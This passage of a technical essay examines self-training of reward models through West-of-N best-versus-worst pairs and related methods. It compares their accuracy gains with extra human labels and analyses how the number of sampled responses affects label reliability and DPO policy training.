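samples. Take means that are 1 point apart and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. If it is 1.5, it comes at about seven. The formula is only a first approximation, especially for a number as small as seven, but it shows how much depends on a property that accuracy tests do not report. For best-versus-worst pairs there is a further consequence. When wrong answers have the wider spread, they eventually fill both ends of the ranking, and the pair then compares one wrong answer with another.

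### Which case do real scorers resemble?

The available measurements mostly support the benign case. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat and found that the scores were roughly normal. This suggests that the error is light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because they could observe only the scores, not the errors. They also write that the independence of error and quality "seems to be violated in practice". The scores had a longer tail at the bottom than at the top. This matters more for West-of-N than for best-of-N because West-of-N also uses the lowest-scoring response.

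Gui and colleagues used tasks with verifiable answers, so they could check quality directly. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with pools of 32 responses, and compared the four highest-scoring responses in each pool with the pool as a whole. The top four were correct less often in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. One of the failing models was Nemotron-340B, which shows that large models can fail too. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct answers by 7.6 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

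Average ranking accuracy also predicted where a limit on N would help, about as well as a statistic computed only from the top scores. It is therefore a better warning sign in practice than the rare-error example suggests. But Gui and colleagues examined only the top of the ranking, and only on tasks where a program or an answer key can decide what is correct, unlike summaries and conversations.

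The direct evidence for summaries comes from Pace and colleagues, who built West-of-N pairs from Reddit posts at several values of N and prompted GPT-4 to judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the teacher's labels more often as N grew, up to 64, the largest value they used. At large N, it agreed with those labels much more often than it agreed with human annotators' confident labels on the human comparisons.

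Pace and colleagues had expected the curve to turn down eventually, because they thought that with a large enough N the search would find responses that exploit the teacher's errors. They saw no downturn up to N = 64, which they considered the practical limit for their experiments. This makes frequent large errors unlikely, at least any that GPT-4 would notice, but rare ones are harder to rule out. If the scorer in the earlier example made its huge errors on one response in a thousand in each direction, instead of one in a hundred, 99.6% of the labels at N = 64 would still be correct.

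GPT-4 is also an imperfect substitute for human readers. If the teacher and GPT-4 both favored longer summaries, the selected pairs would differ more in length as N grew, and the two models would agree more often whether or not people agreed with them. GPT-4 agreed with the teacher more often than with confident human annotators. This could be because the selected pairs differ more clearly in quality, or because the two models share preferences that people do not. Human judgments of the selected pairs would help to separate these explanations, but Pace and colleagues relied on GPT-4 for this check.

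## How much accuracy did reward models gain, and from what?

West-of-N raised a reward model's accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries from 70.9% to 72.5%. When Pace and colleagues doubled the number of human comparisons instead, accuracy reached 71.6%. Both gains are small, and part of West-of-N's gain may have come from the teacher, a pairwise model that was already more accurate than the reward model it was used to train.

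### Half the human labels plus West-of-N

The first experiments used two collections of human comparisons. Reddit TL;DR has 64,000 pairs of model-written summaries. Anthropic's collection has 170,000 pairs of chatbot responses, about 70% compared for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness. Pace and colleagues treated these two parts as separate datasets. The policies and reward models were all versions of T5-XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. In experiments added in the October 2024 revision, West-of-N also helped with Gemma 2B, a smaller Google model, and with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than people, scored the responses.

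The base reward model was trained on half of each dataset's human labels. A comparison model was trained on the withheld half, to show how much human labels for the West-of-N prompts would have improved accuracy.

Pace and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out human comparisons. They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses from the original policy, then had an evaluator judge whether the pick beat a single response from that policy. The evaluators were GPT-4 and what they call the Autorater, a small T5 model trained on human comparisons that were not used to train the reward models. For Reddit summaries, they also ran reinforcement learning against each reward model and evaluated the resulting policies in the same way. The table gives the results for summaries, in per cent.

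| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy where annotators were confident | Best-of-64 win rate, Autorater | Best-of-64 win rate, GPT-4 | Win rate after RL, Autorater | Win rate after RL, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| Half, plus RLAIF | 71.1 | 78.0 | 88.3 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| Half, plus RLCD | 68.8 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 78.2 | 69.0 |
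| All the human labels | 71.6 | 78.4 | 89.7 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
| Half, plus West-of-N | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 70.9 |

West-of-N scored highest in every column. It raised accuracy by 1.6 points, a relative gain of 2.3%. Doubling the human labels added 0.7 points, close to the roughly 1% that Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the summary comparisons, reported in 2020.

With about a thousand prompts, a win rate near 90% has a standard error of about 1 point, and one near 75% about 1.4. The rise in the Autorater win rate from 85.2% to 90.4% is too large to be chance. The rise in the GPT-4 win rate from 72.8% to 75.0% is less certain, and West-of-N's lead in win rates over the full human data is well within the noise. Pace and colleagues also report the base model's Autorater win rate as 85.2% in one table and 86.1% in two others, which is another reason to ignore differences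 of a point or less.

The Anthropic results support a more modest claim, that West-of-N does about as well as doubling the human labels. West-of-N raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% on the helpfulness comparisons and from 70.2% to 72.3% on the harmlessness comparisons, while training on all the human labels gave 66.1% and 72.3%. Best-of-64 win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 77.5% to 80.9% for helpfulness and from 72.3% to 81.8% for harmlessness, slightly below the 81.6% and 82.7% reached with all the human labels.

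The comparison between West-of-N and RLAIF is less direct than the table suggests, because RLAIF received no fresh responses from the policy. West-of-N's lead therefore combines the effects of using on-policy responses, choosing the best and worst of them, and having a teacher trained on human comparisons. For RLAIF, Google's PaLM 2 labelled the pairs whose human labels Pace and colleagues had withheld, so RLAIF differs from training on all the human labels only in who supplied the second half. On summaries, PaLM 2's labels were nearly as useful as people's (71.1% against 71.6%). On harmlessness, RLAIF lowered the Autorater's best-of-64 win rate from 70.1% to 60.8%. Pace and colleagues suggest that the labelling model could not always recognise harmful content as well as people can.

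RLCD, which labels pairs by construction, lowered accuracy on summaries by 2.1 points. Pace and colleagues attribute the drop to its off-policy responses. But on harmlessness, RLCD's off-policy pairs raised accuracy to 72.1%, nearly matching West-of-N.

### Which part of the method produces the gain?

Pace and colleagues varied the pairs they added to half of the summary data and kept the rest of the setup the same.

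| Pairs added | Accuracy | Accuracy where annotators were confident | Best-of-64 win rate, Autorater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Two random responses | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| The best response and a random one | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| The best response and the worst | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

Training on self-labelled random pairs, equivalent to West-of-N with N = 2, made the reward model slightly worse. Pace and colleagues attribute this to the number of wrong labels. As N grew and the labels improved, the student's accuracy rose above the base model's.

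Label quality doesn't explain the third row, though. In the earlier example with normal errors, the scorer labels 75% of random pairs correctly, and the same calculation gives about 90% for best-versus-random pairs. Yet these pairs gave the lowest accuracy of all, while the win rate rose by 1.8 points. They may mostly teach the student to recognise excellent summaries, which helps it pick the best of 64 but helps little with ordinary test pairs, where neither summary is exceptional. The 0.7-point difference from random pairs could also be chance.

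The confidence filter, which also improves label quality, raised both accuracy and best-of-64 win rates. Stiennon and colleagues, however, had found that keeping only the confident human labels made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Filtering shrinks a human dataset that is expensive to replace, whereas a policy can always generate more responses. Human labels on close pairs also still contain information about what people prefer, while the teacher model's labels on such pairs are little better than guesses.

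The likelihood filter, which drops the pairs least typical of the policy, raised accuracy less than the confidence filter did, but it improved the reward model's picks from the policy's own samples. Larger values of N counteract this filter because the best and worst of 64 responses are both less typical of the policy than the best and worst of four. Even at N = 64, both were far more likely under the policy than the responses in the human dataset.

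Pace and colleagues trained the base reward model on three kinds of labels to vary its quality. Self-training raised accuracy from 60.3% to 61.1% with RLCD labels, from 68.6% to 69.9% with RLAIF labels, and from 70.9% to 72.5% with human labels. Better base models gained more. RLAIF combined with West-of-N used no human comparisons, and its best-of-64 picks had an Autorater win rate of 86.2%, about the same as the win rate for picks by the base model trained on human labels.

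### How much of the gain is distillation?

Training a student to reproduce a stronger model's judgments is called distillation. The base model in these tables is pointwise, but a pairwise teacher labelled the new pairs. Both were trained on the same half of the human comparisons, and the teacher was more accurate before any self-training.

| Dataset | Pointwise base model | Pairwise teacher | Pointwise student | Pointwise model with all human labels |
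|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 70.9 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 65.5 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

On summaries, the student matched its teacher, closing a gap of 1.6 points. On helpfulness, it ended just below the teacher. It beat the teacher only on harmlessness, by 0.9 points. The student could have achieved the first two results just by learning to imitate the pairwise model.

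Two ablations show that distillation explains only part of the gain. Random pairs labelled by the same teacher lowered accuracy, when distillation alone should have raised it. Choosing the best and worst responses is therefore necessary, although it may work by making the teacher's knowledge easier to pass on. Pace and colleagues also tried a pointwise teacher, which has no advantage in format over its student. The gains were smaller, and fewer of the labels matched GPT-4's. The gain that remained can't come from a pairwise teacher's advantage, so it is the clearest sign of self-training in the narrow sense, and the pairwise teacher accounts for the rest.

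The distilled part of the gain is just as useful to a developer who needs a pointwise scorer, because it gives them the pairwise model's extra accuracy with one call per response. But it weakens the comparison with human labels, because the reward model trained on all the human labels had no pairwise teacher, though its developer could easily have trained one. The pairwise model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the full set of summary comparisons was slightly more accurate than the West-of-N student. A fairer test would compare students that both had a pairwise teacher.

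### A second round

The second round, in which the first student became the teacher, had mixed results on the summary data.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy where annotators were confident | Best-of-64 win rate, Autorater | Best-of-64 win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.9 | 78.0 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| After round one | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 75.0 |
| After round two | 71.5 | 78.4 | 91.2 | 80.8 |

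The second student lost 1.0 of the 1.6 accuracy points gained in the first round, yet GPT-4 preferred its picks more often. Pace and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two tests. The held-out human comparisons used to measure accuracy contain off-policy summaries, while the second student had learned from high-scoring summaries like those it chose among in the GPT-4 test.

That explanation is plausible, but the two evaluators give different estimates of how much the picks improved. The win rate rose by 5.8 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 0.8 points, which is within the noise, with the Autorater. The Autorater's win rate had less room to rise, but the Autorater is also the evaluator that was trained on human comparisons. The results would look much the same if the second round had moved the reward model towards preferences that it shares with GPT-4 but not with people.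 Accuracy on old human pairs can't show which explanation is right, because it may not be a suitable measure.

### Labelling pairs that already exist

A developer can also self-train a reward model without sampling new responses. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) started with a preference dataset, kept 15% of its labels and had the reward model fill in some of the rest. The gains were much larger than those of West-of-N, but the reward model also had much more room to improve.

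The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a seed reward model on the labelled 15%.
2. Have it estimate, for each of the two responses in every unlabelled pair, the probability that the response is good.
3. Keep the pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few such pairs remain, switch to pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad.
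4. Retrain on the selected pairs together with those from earlier rounds, and return to step 2. Stop when neither rule finds enough pairs.

Huang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, up to 0.75 and 0.25 for the first rule, but chose the loosest ones in every case. A pair could pass with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, so their term for the selected data, "high-confidence", overstates the confidence required. West-of-N selects pairs that its teacher separates much more widely.

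These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, in per cent:

| Dataset | 15% of the labels | 15%, plus self-training | All the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| StackOverflow | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Across these four datasets and three models, self-training added 7.9 points on average. In five of the twelve combinations, the self-trained model was more accurate than one trained on all the labels.

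The seed models are surprisingly weak, however. Going from 15% of the labels to all of them takes about 2.7 doublings. Pace and colleagues measured a gain of 0.7 points per doubling on Reddit summaries, so the seed model should have been about 2 points below the model trained on all the labels. It was 10.6 points below on summaries and 13.6 on helpfulness. The estimate is rough, because the models differ and the first doublings probably matter more, but it suggests that the seed models were undertrained. The later rounds add training steps as well as labels, so some of the recovery may come from training for longer. Training a seed model for as many steps on its original 15% would test this.

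The first round brought the largest improvement, 4.5 points on average, and the second brought the smallest. Accuracy fell in the second round in one case, Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues attribute this to too many similar, easy pairs, and credit the switch to the second selection rule with the improvement in round three. They also present a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided the seed model and its confident labels are right more than half the time. But they assert the crucial step, that retraining on such labels can't lower accuracy, without proving it. There is no obvious reason why a model that is right 70% of the time would improve from labels that are right 55% of the time, and the fall in round two is a counterexample.

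Later methods aim to make the labels more reliable. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a judge, stores the pseudo-labels that each example received in earlier rounds and uses their consistency to decide the next one. This reduces the influence of a single odd label but protects less against a systematic error, which would recur in every round.

Huang and colleagues got their best result when they started with more human labels. Self-training with 60% of the helpfulness labels reached 71.8%, compared with 70.5% from human labels on every pair. A reward model learns about human preferences only from people's choices, but its label can be better than one person's because it draws on thousands of those choices, while individual annotators make mistakes and disagree about close pairs. Dropping the pairs on which the model has low confidence also removes some of the noisiest comparisons. The difference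 in training length is again another possible cause.

Self-training had a smaller effect on the policies trained with these reward models. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Llama 3 8B trained with the self-trained reward model won 36% of comparisons with the policy it started from and lost 29%. Against a policy trained with the fully labelled reward model, it won 30% and lost 36%.

The method of He and colleagues, which also labels existing pairs, produced similar gains on RewardBench, a test of reward models across chat, safety and reasoning. Gemma 2B started with 175,000 labels, a quarter of the data, and rose from 52.4% to 62.5% in three rounds, compared with 65.8% when trained on all the labels. Llama 3 8B started with 43,750 labels, a sixteenth of the data, and rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% when trained on all the labels.

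He and colleagues also self-trained PairRM, a ready-made 0.4-billion-parameter reward model, without adding human labels. Its average score rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, almost entirely because its safety score rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. Its score on a category of difficult chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. The conflict between ordinary and difficult chat questions was strongest in smaller models. He and colleagues blame opposing length biases, since the ordinary questions tend to favour longer answers and the difficult ones shorter answers.

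### The same kind of data with a better-informed teacher

None of these experiments varies the teacher's knowledge while holding the responses fixed. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) comes closest. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only 1,000 human comparisons, then enlarged the dataset up to eightfold with new responses, labelled in several ways. To evaluate the reward models, they had each one pick the best of 16 responses and averaged the scores that a separate, stronger reward model gave the picks. The figures below are these average scores, and higher is better.

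| Source of the added labels, at eight times the data | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No added pairs | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| The reward model's own scores | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| The language model prompted as a judge | 1.77 | 0.95 |
| A reward model trained on over 100,000 comparisons | 1.93 | 1.23 |

Training on its own labels improved the reward model about a third as much as training on the teacher's labels did on the Anthropic data, and about a ninth as much on summaries. The teacher also paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as West-of-N does, but it had been trained on a hundred times more human comparisons. Those extra comparisons probably account for most of its advantage. A developer who reads of large gains from best-versus-worst pairs should therefore check what data the teacher was trained on.

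Tao and colleagues propose a different method, LENS, which generates new embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent responses) instead of text. It takes the embeddings of responses that humans have compared, compresses each from 4,096 numbers to 16, adds small random changes, and expands the results into new embeddings. Each new embedding automatically gets the label, "preferred" or "rejected", that humans gave the original response.

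With eight times the data, LENS scored 2.20 on the Anthropic data and 1.48 on summaries. Both scores are higher than those from the well-informed teacher, even though LENS used only the 1,000 human comparisons and took 0.4 hours, against 5.2 for generating and labelling text. The added pairs contain no new human judgments. They probably help by forcing the reward model to score similar responses similarly, much as dropout helps self-training for translation. Self-labelled text pairs may help partly in the same way. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because LENS trains a small network on fixed embeddings, while the text methods in the table retrain the language model itself. However, the same small network trained on text pairs reached only 1.73 and 1.11, so the architecture doesn't explain the advantage.

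### Why gains shrink as the label budget grows

The pattern is clearest for Llama 3 8B, because He and colleagues also trained that model on a quarter of the human labels without self-training.

| Labels used | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 68.8 |
| One sixteenth, plus three rounds of self-training | 84.2 |
| One quarter | 83.7 |
| All | 86.2 |

Self-training from a sixteenth of the labels improved accuracy slightly more than collecting four times as many labels would have, saving about 131,000 human comparisons. But a model trained on a quarter of the labels was already only 2.5 points below the fully labelled model, so He et al. started from a sixteenth to leave more room for improvement. The 15-point gain therefore depends heavily on this starting point.

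Huang and colleagues found the same on StackOverflow, by far their largest dataset, where even 15% of the labels is a very large number of comparisons. Self-training added an average of 2.4 points there, compared with 9.7 on the other three datasets. For Llama 3 8B, adding the remaining 85% of the human labels did not improve accuracy.

Self-labelled pairs mostly extend what the model learned from human labels to responses those labels did not cover. There are many such responses when human labels are scarce. Once the model has been trained on many human labels, it already ranks most of the confident pairs correctly by a wide margin, so training on them corrects almost nothing. The model could still learn from close pairs, but its own labels are least reliable there, and the confidence rules discard those pairs.

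But more human labels also make a better teacher, and Pace and colleagues found that better teachers produced larger gains. The two findings are compatible because their three teachers differed in the source of their labels, and none had seen labelled responses from the policy, so on-policy pairs could add something in every case. A teacher barely better than chance produces labels too poor to help much, while even good labels add little once the teacher is nearly as accurate as the data allows. The largest gains should lie somewhere between the two.

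West-of-N can escape part of this limit because it adds responses from the current policy as well as labels. The self-training in *GRAM-R²* (2025) is also meant to add more than labels, by improving the written reasoning behind the verdict. The human labels record only which response won. Training starts from about a million labelled comparisons, far beyond the point where He and colleagues expected self-training to help, and then runs for three rounds on unlabelled data.

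## How many responses should be sampled, and are the extremes the right pair?

Sampling more responses makes the label more reliable, but it also makes the pair easier, so the student learns less from it. In the earlier example with normal errors, raising N from 2 to 64 increases the share of correct labels from 75% to 99.9% and the average gap between the two scores from 1.1 to 4.7 standard deviations. If one standard deviation equals one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the student already scores responses as its teacher does, the student's correction at the average gap falls from 0.24 to 0.009.

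Best-versus-worst pairs leave out close comparisons, which matter more as training goes on. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an overrated response near the top gains far more than one near the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al.) concludes that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide reinforcement learning, even if the reward model gets the worst ones wrong. But a best-versus-worst pair rarely compares two good responses. On-policy sampling helps somewhat, because the worst responses get better as the policy improves.

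Developers who pay people for labels often look for close pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes methods that choose pairs by Fisher information, a measure of how much a label should narrow down the model's parameters. If the score is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x,y)$ of a response's features, one comparison contributes

$$p(1-p)\,(\phi-\phi')(\phi-\phi')^\top,$$

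where $p$ is the predicted preference probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.009 at a gap of 4.7. The ideal pair for a human annotator therefore has very different features but similar scores. It is a terrible pair for self-training, because the scorer's own label would be close to a coin toss. Human labels on close pairs can disappoint too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a label can be completely random and still carry almost no information about the gap, as happens when an annotator pays little attention.

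### What a Bradley–Terry model learns from the best of N

With the error-free oracle that Pukdee and colleagues assume, N affects only which responses the data compare.

Their cleanest case takes the preferred and rejected responses from separate pools. Let $P_+(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ appears as the preferred one, and $P_-(y)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. The data then contain "$y$ over $y'$" in proportion to $P_+(y)P_-(y')$, and the reverse in proportion to $P_+(y')P_-(y)$. A Bradley–Terry model sets the score gap to the log of the ratio between these two, so with unlimited data it learns

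$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{P_+(y\mid x)}{P_-(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt.

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a sampled response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, the chances of $y$ being the best or the worst of N are

$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N, \qquad P_{\text{worst}}(y) = (1-F^-(y))^N - (1-F(y))^N.$$

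The first formula takes the chance that all N samples score no higher than $y$ and subtracts the chance that they all score lower. When every individual response is improbable, $F$ and $F^-$ nearly coincide at the response's percentile $u$. The target for best against worst then simplifies to

$$r \approx (N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u} + c.$$

This target ranks the responses correctly for every N, but the gaps between their scores grow with N. When a response at the 60th percentile is compared with one at the median, the target gives the better one a 60% chance of winning at N = 2, 77% at N = 4, and 99.8% at N = 16. The responses are the same each time, so these figures cannot all be the share of people who would prefer the better one. In reinforcement learning, wider gaps have the same effect as a smaller penalty coefficient $\beta$, so a developer who raises N may have to retune $\beta$.

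West-of-N takes both responses from one pool, so the better one is always labeled as preferred. Widening the score gap between them therefore always lowers the loss, and no finite set of scores minimizes it. Pukdee and colleagues cap the scores and prove that the solution approaches the separate-pool target, with an error of at most $c\rho^N$ for some $\rho$ below 1. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because, in the proof, $\rho$ depends on the probabilities of the single best and single worst possible responses. These are tiny for a language model, which puts $\rho$ very close to 1. The error is also averaged over the training pairs, which cover fewer different responses as N grows.

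| Preferred and rejected response | Closed-form target | Accuracy guarantee | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N, and an independent sample | Yes | Yes | Synthetic data |
| Best of N, and worst of a separate N | Yes | No | Synthetic data |
| Best of N, and a random one from the same pool | Only approached as N grows | No | Real prompts |
| Best and worst of the same N (West-of-N) | Only approached as N grows | No | Real prompts |

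### Wider margins, weaker links

A wide gap in the target helps because a small estimation error is less likely to reverse the order. The drawback is that the data compare fewer kinds of responses. Two reward models might agree on every training pair and disagree on the pairs that matter in use, and the data could not show which was right. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with the connectivity

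$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2]},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the gap that reward model $f$ gives to a pair. A value near zero means that some pair of models differs widely on the test comparisons and hardly at all on the training ones.

If the policy could write only the eight guitar summaries, a very large N would always produce the pair A over G, and the data for that prompt would not show how the other six rank. If the rejected response were instead sampled independently, A would still be paired with each of the other seven. A real reward model can also apply what it learned from other prompts, so it does not have to learn each prompt's order from that prompt's pairs alone.

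When the best response is paired with an independent sample, the error term in the accuracy guarantee is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$. Raising N increases $N^2$ but tends to reduce $\lambda$, so an intermediate N can be best. The guarantee does not extend to best-versus-worst pairs. Even when the best and worst come from separate pools, the upper bound on connectivity does not shrink towards zero as N grows. The claim that best-versus-worst pairs lose connectivity is therefore supported by reasoning like that in the guitar example and by measurements, which showed a decline on synthetic data.

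Pukdee and colleagues draw two design principles from the theory:

- Use a larger N when preference labels are scarce. When labels are cheap and generation is the bottleneck, use a smaller N and build more pairs.
- Shape the sampled responses so that many of them rank between the ones that the reward model will have to tell apart. This widens the gaps where they matter, whereas raising N widens all of them.

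### Testing the two principles

The synthetic experiment used 16 items and a small neural network, and paired the best response with an independent sample. Larger N gave higher accuracy on small datasets. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8.

On real prompts from UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, acted as the oracle. Larger N again helped on small datasets, while smaller N matched it on large ones but never did better. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when there were few pairs, and the two did about equally well when there were many.

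In one comparison, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but the pairs at N = 2 needed half as many generated responses. A tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, so finding the best responses for the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the pairs at N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues recommend the larger N when human labels are scarce, partly because they put the number of comparisons at about $\log_2 N$, which is actually the number of rounds. The smaller N therefore requires less generation and less labeling, unless annotators can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

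When the teacher makes mistakes, self-training needs a larger N mainly to get reliable labels. Pace and colleagues found that N = 2 made the student worse, even though the first principle favours a small N when labels require only computation. The analysis leaves out the gain in reliability when it assumes that an oracle supplies the labels.

To test the second principle, Pukdee and colleagues made responses in chosen score ranges more or less common, then trained on 512 best-versus-random pairs with N = 4. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On school mathematics, removing middling responses helped, because the policy was already strong and its middling answers scored about as well as the test's correct answers. A developer therefore needs to know where in the score range the important comparisons lie before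 changing the mix of responses.

### When policies train on the extremes

Sampling more responses can make best-versus-worst pairs worse for training a policy. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and trained four language models by DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They then measured the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 questions with reference answers.

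The clearest decline was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also tested with 400 samples. Its win rate was 23.8% before training, 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. A win rate near 45% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the rise from 5 to 20 samples could be chance. The fall from 20 to 400 samples is about two standard errors of the difference. The base Llama model's win rate fluctuated without a clear gain. Of the two Mistral models, one declined and the other improved slightly before declining.

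Xiao and colleagues then chose pairs by their position in each prompt's score distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples, in per cent:

| Rejected response | Preferred response has the highest score | Preferred response is at $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
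| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

The paper recommends a rejected response that scores $\mu-2\sigma$. If the scores are normally distributed, this is roughly the ninth-lowest of 400, so skipping the lowest eight or so responses gained 7 points. Pairs with very close scores performed worst.

Best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which they attribute to overfitting. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They argue that the loss flattens when the gap is this wide, leaving little to learn except the peculiarities of outliers.

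The part about outliers is more convincing than the part about the gap. As *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) also points out, DPO receives only the preferred and rejected responses, not their scores, so a wide score gap does not flatten the loss directly. The table is also evidence against the gap as the main cause, since moving the preferred response down from the top to $\mu+2\sigma$ narrows the gap but brought no improvement while the rejected response stayed at the bottom. The lowest-scoring responses themselves seem to be the problem. They may contain failures that the policy hardly ever produces, so learning to avoid them would help little.

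In practice, Xiao and colleagues pair the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones. With this method, win rates rose as the number of samples grew to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, although they describe it as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. The method probably still works because, in the table, any rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ does nearly as well.

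This also resolves an apparent conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), in which best-versus-worst pairs gave the highest AlpacaEval scores on two datasets. That study had only five responses per prompt, so its worst response was also the worst of five. On UltraFeedback, the policy scored 36.5% with these pairs and 33.6% when the rejected response was the second-best. Lowering the quality of the preferred response reduced the score much more, to 25.8% when the second-worst response was preferred to the worst.

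Other DPO experiments also favour pairs with good responses and a clear but not extreme gap. *AIR* (2025) got better policies from pairs scored 9 and 7 than from pairs scored 3 and 1. In *RS-DPO* (2024), best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs, but keeping every pair whose gap exceeded a threshold worked better than either. Close pairs may need a different loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applies DPO to the easy pairs and, instead of discarding the difficult ones as uninformative, uses them for ordinary fine-tuning.

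### Do these results apply to reward models?

There is a mathematical reason to expect some carry-over. Pan and colleagues show that, if the preferred and rejected responses are independent, the optimal DPO policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{P_+(y\mid x)}{P_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The log of the ratio in brackets is the score that a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from the same pairs, so any distortion in the ratio affects both models.

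A reward model that exaggerates the gaps between responses still picks the right one in best-of-N as long as its ranking is correct, but a DPO policy converts those gaps into probabilities, so the exaggeration affects what it generates. The policy also has to write good responses itself, which is why the quality of the preferred response matters. Pan and colleagues found that when the gap stayed about the same, better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points, whereas when the preferred responses were identical, a wider gap added only about 1 point. A reward model only has to rank responses, and it needs to recognise bad ones as well as good ones.

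The experimental results are consistent with this. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained by DPO, replacing the lowest-scoring response with an average one raised the win rate from 42.0% to 48.2%. But when Pace and colleagues replaced the worst response with a random one, their reward model became less accurate. Some of that drop in accuracy may come from extra labelling errors, though Pukdee and colleagues had no labelling errors and still found best-versus-worst pairs at least as good as best-versus-random ones.

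The training target is therefore a likely reason why West-of-N kept improving up to N = 64, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse with 60 samples than with 20. The tasks and models also differed. The T5 policy in the West-of-N experiments wrote short summaries, and even the worst of 64 is probably still recognisable as a summary. Xiao and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on open-ended requests, where responses can fail in more strange ways. Half of the West-of-N training data was human comparisons, including close ones, whereas the DPO policies trained only on the constructed pairs. The likelihood filter, which improved the West-of-N reward model's picks, may also have removed some of the odd responses that are avoided by choosing the rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$.

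None of this shows that reward models would keep improving beyond N = 64. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings best-of-N became less accurate as N grew. A larger N could therefore make the preference labels less accurate, in addition to making the pairs easier to tell apart.

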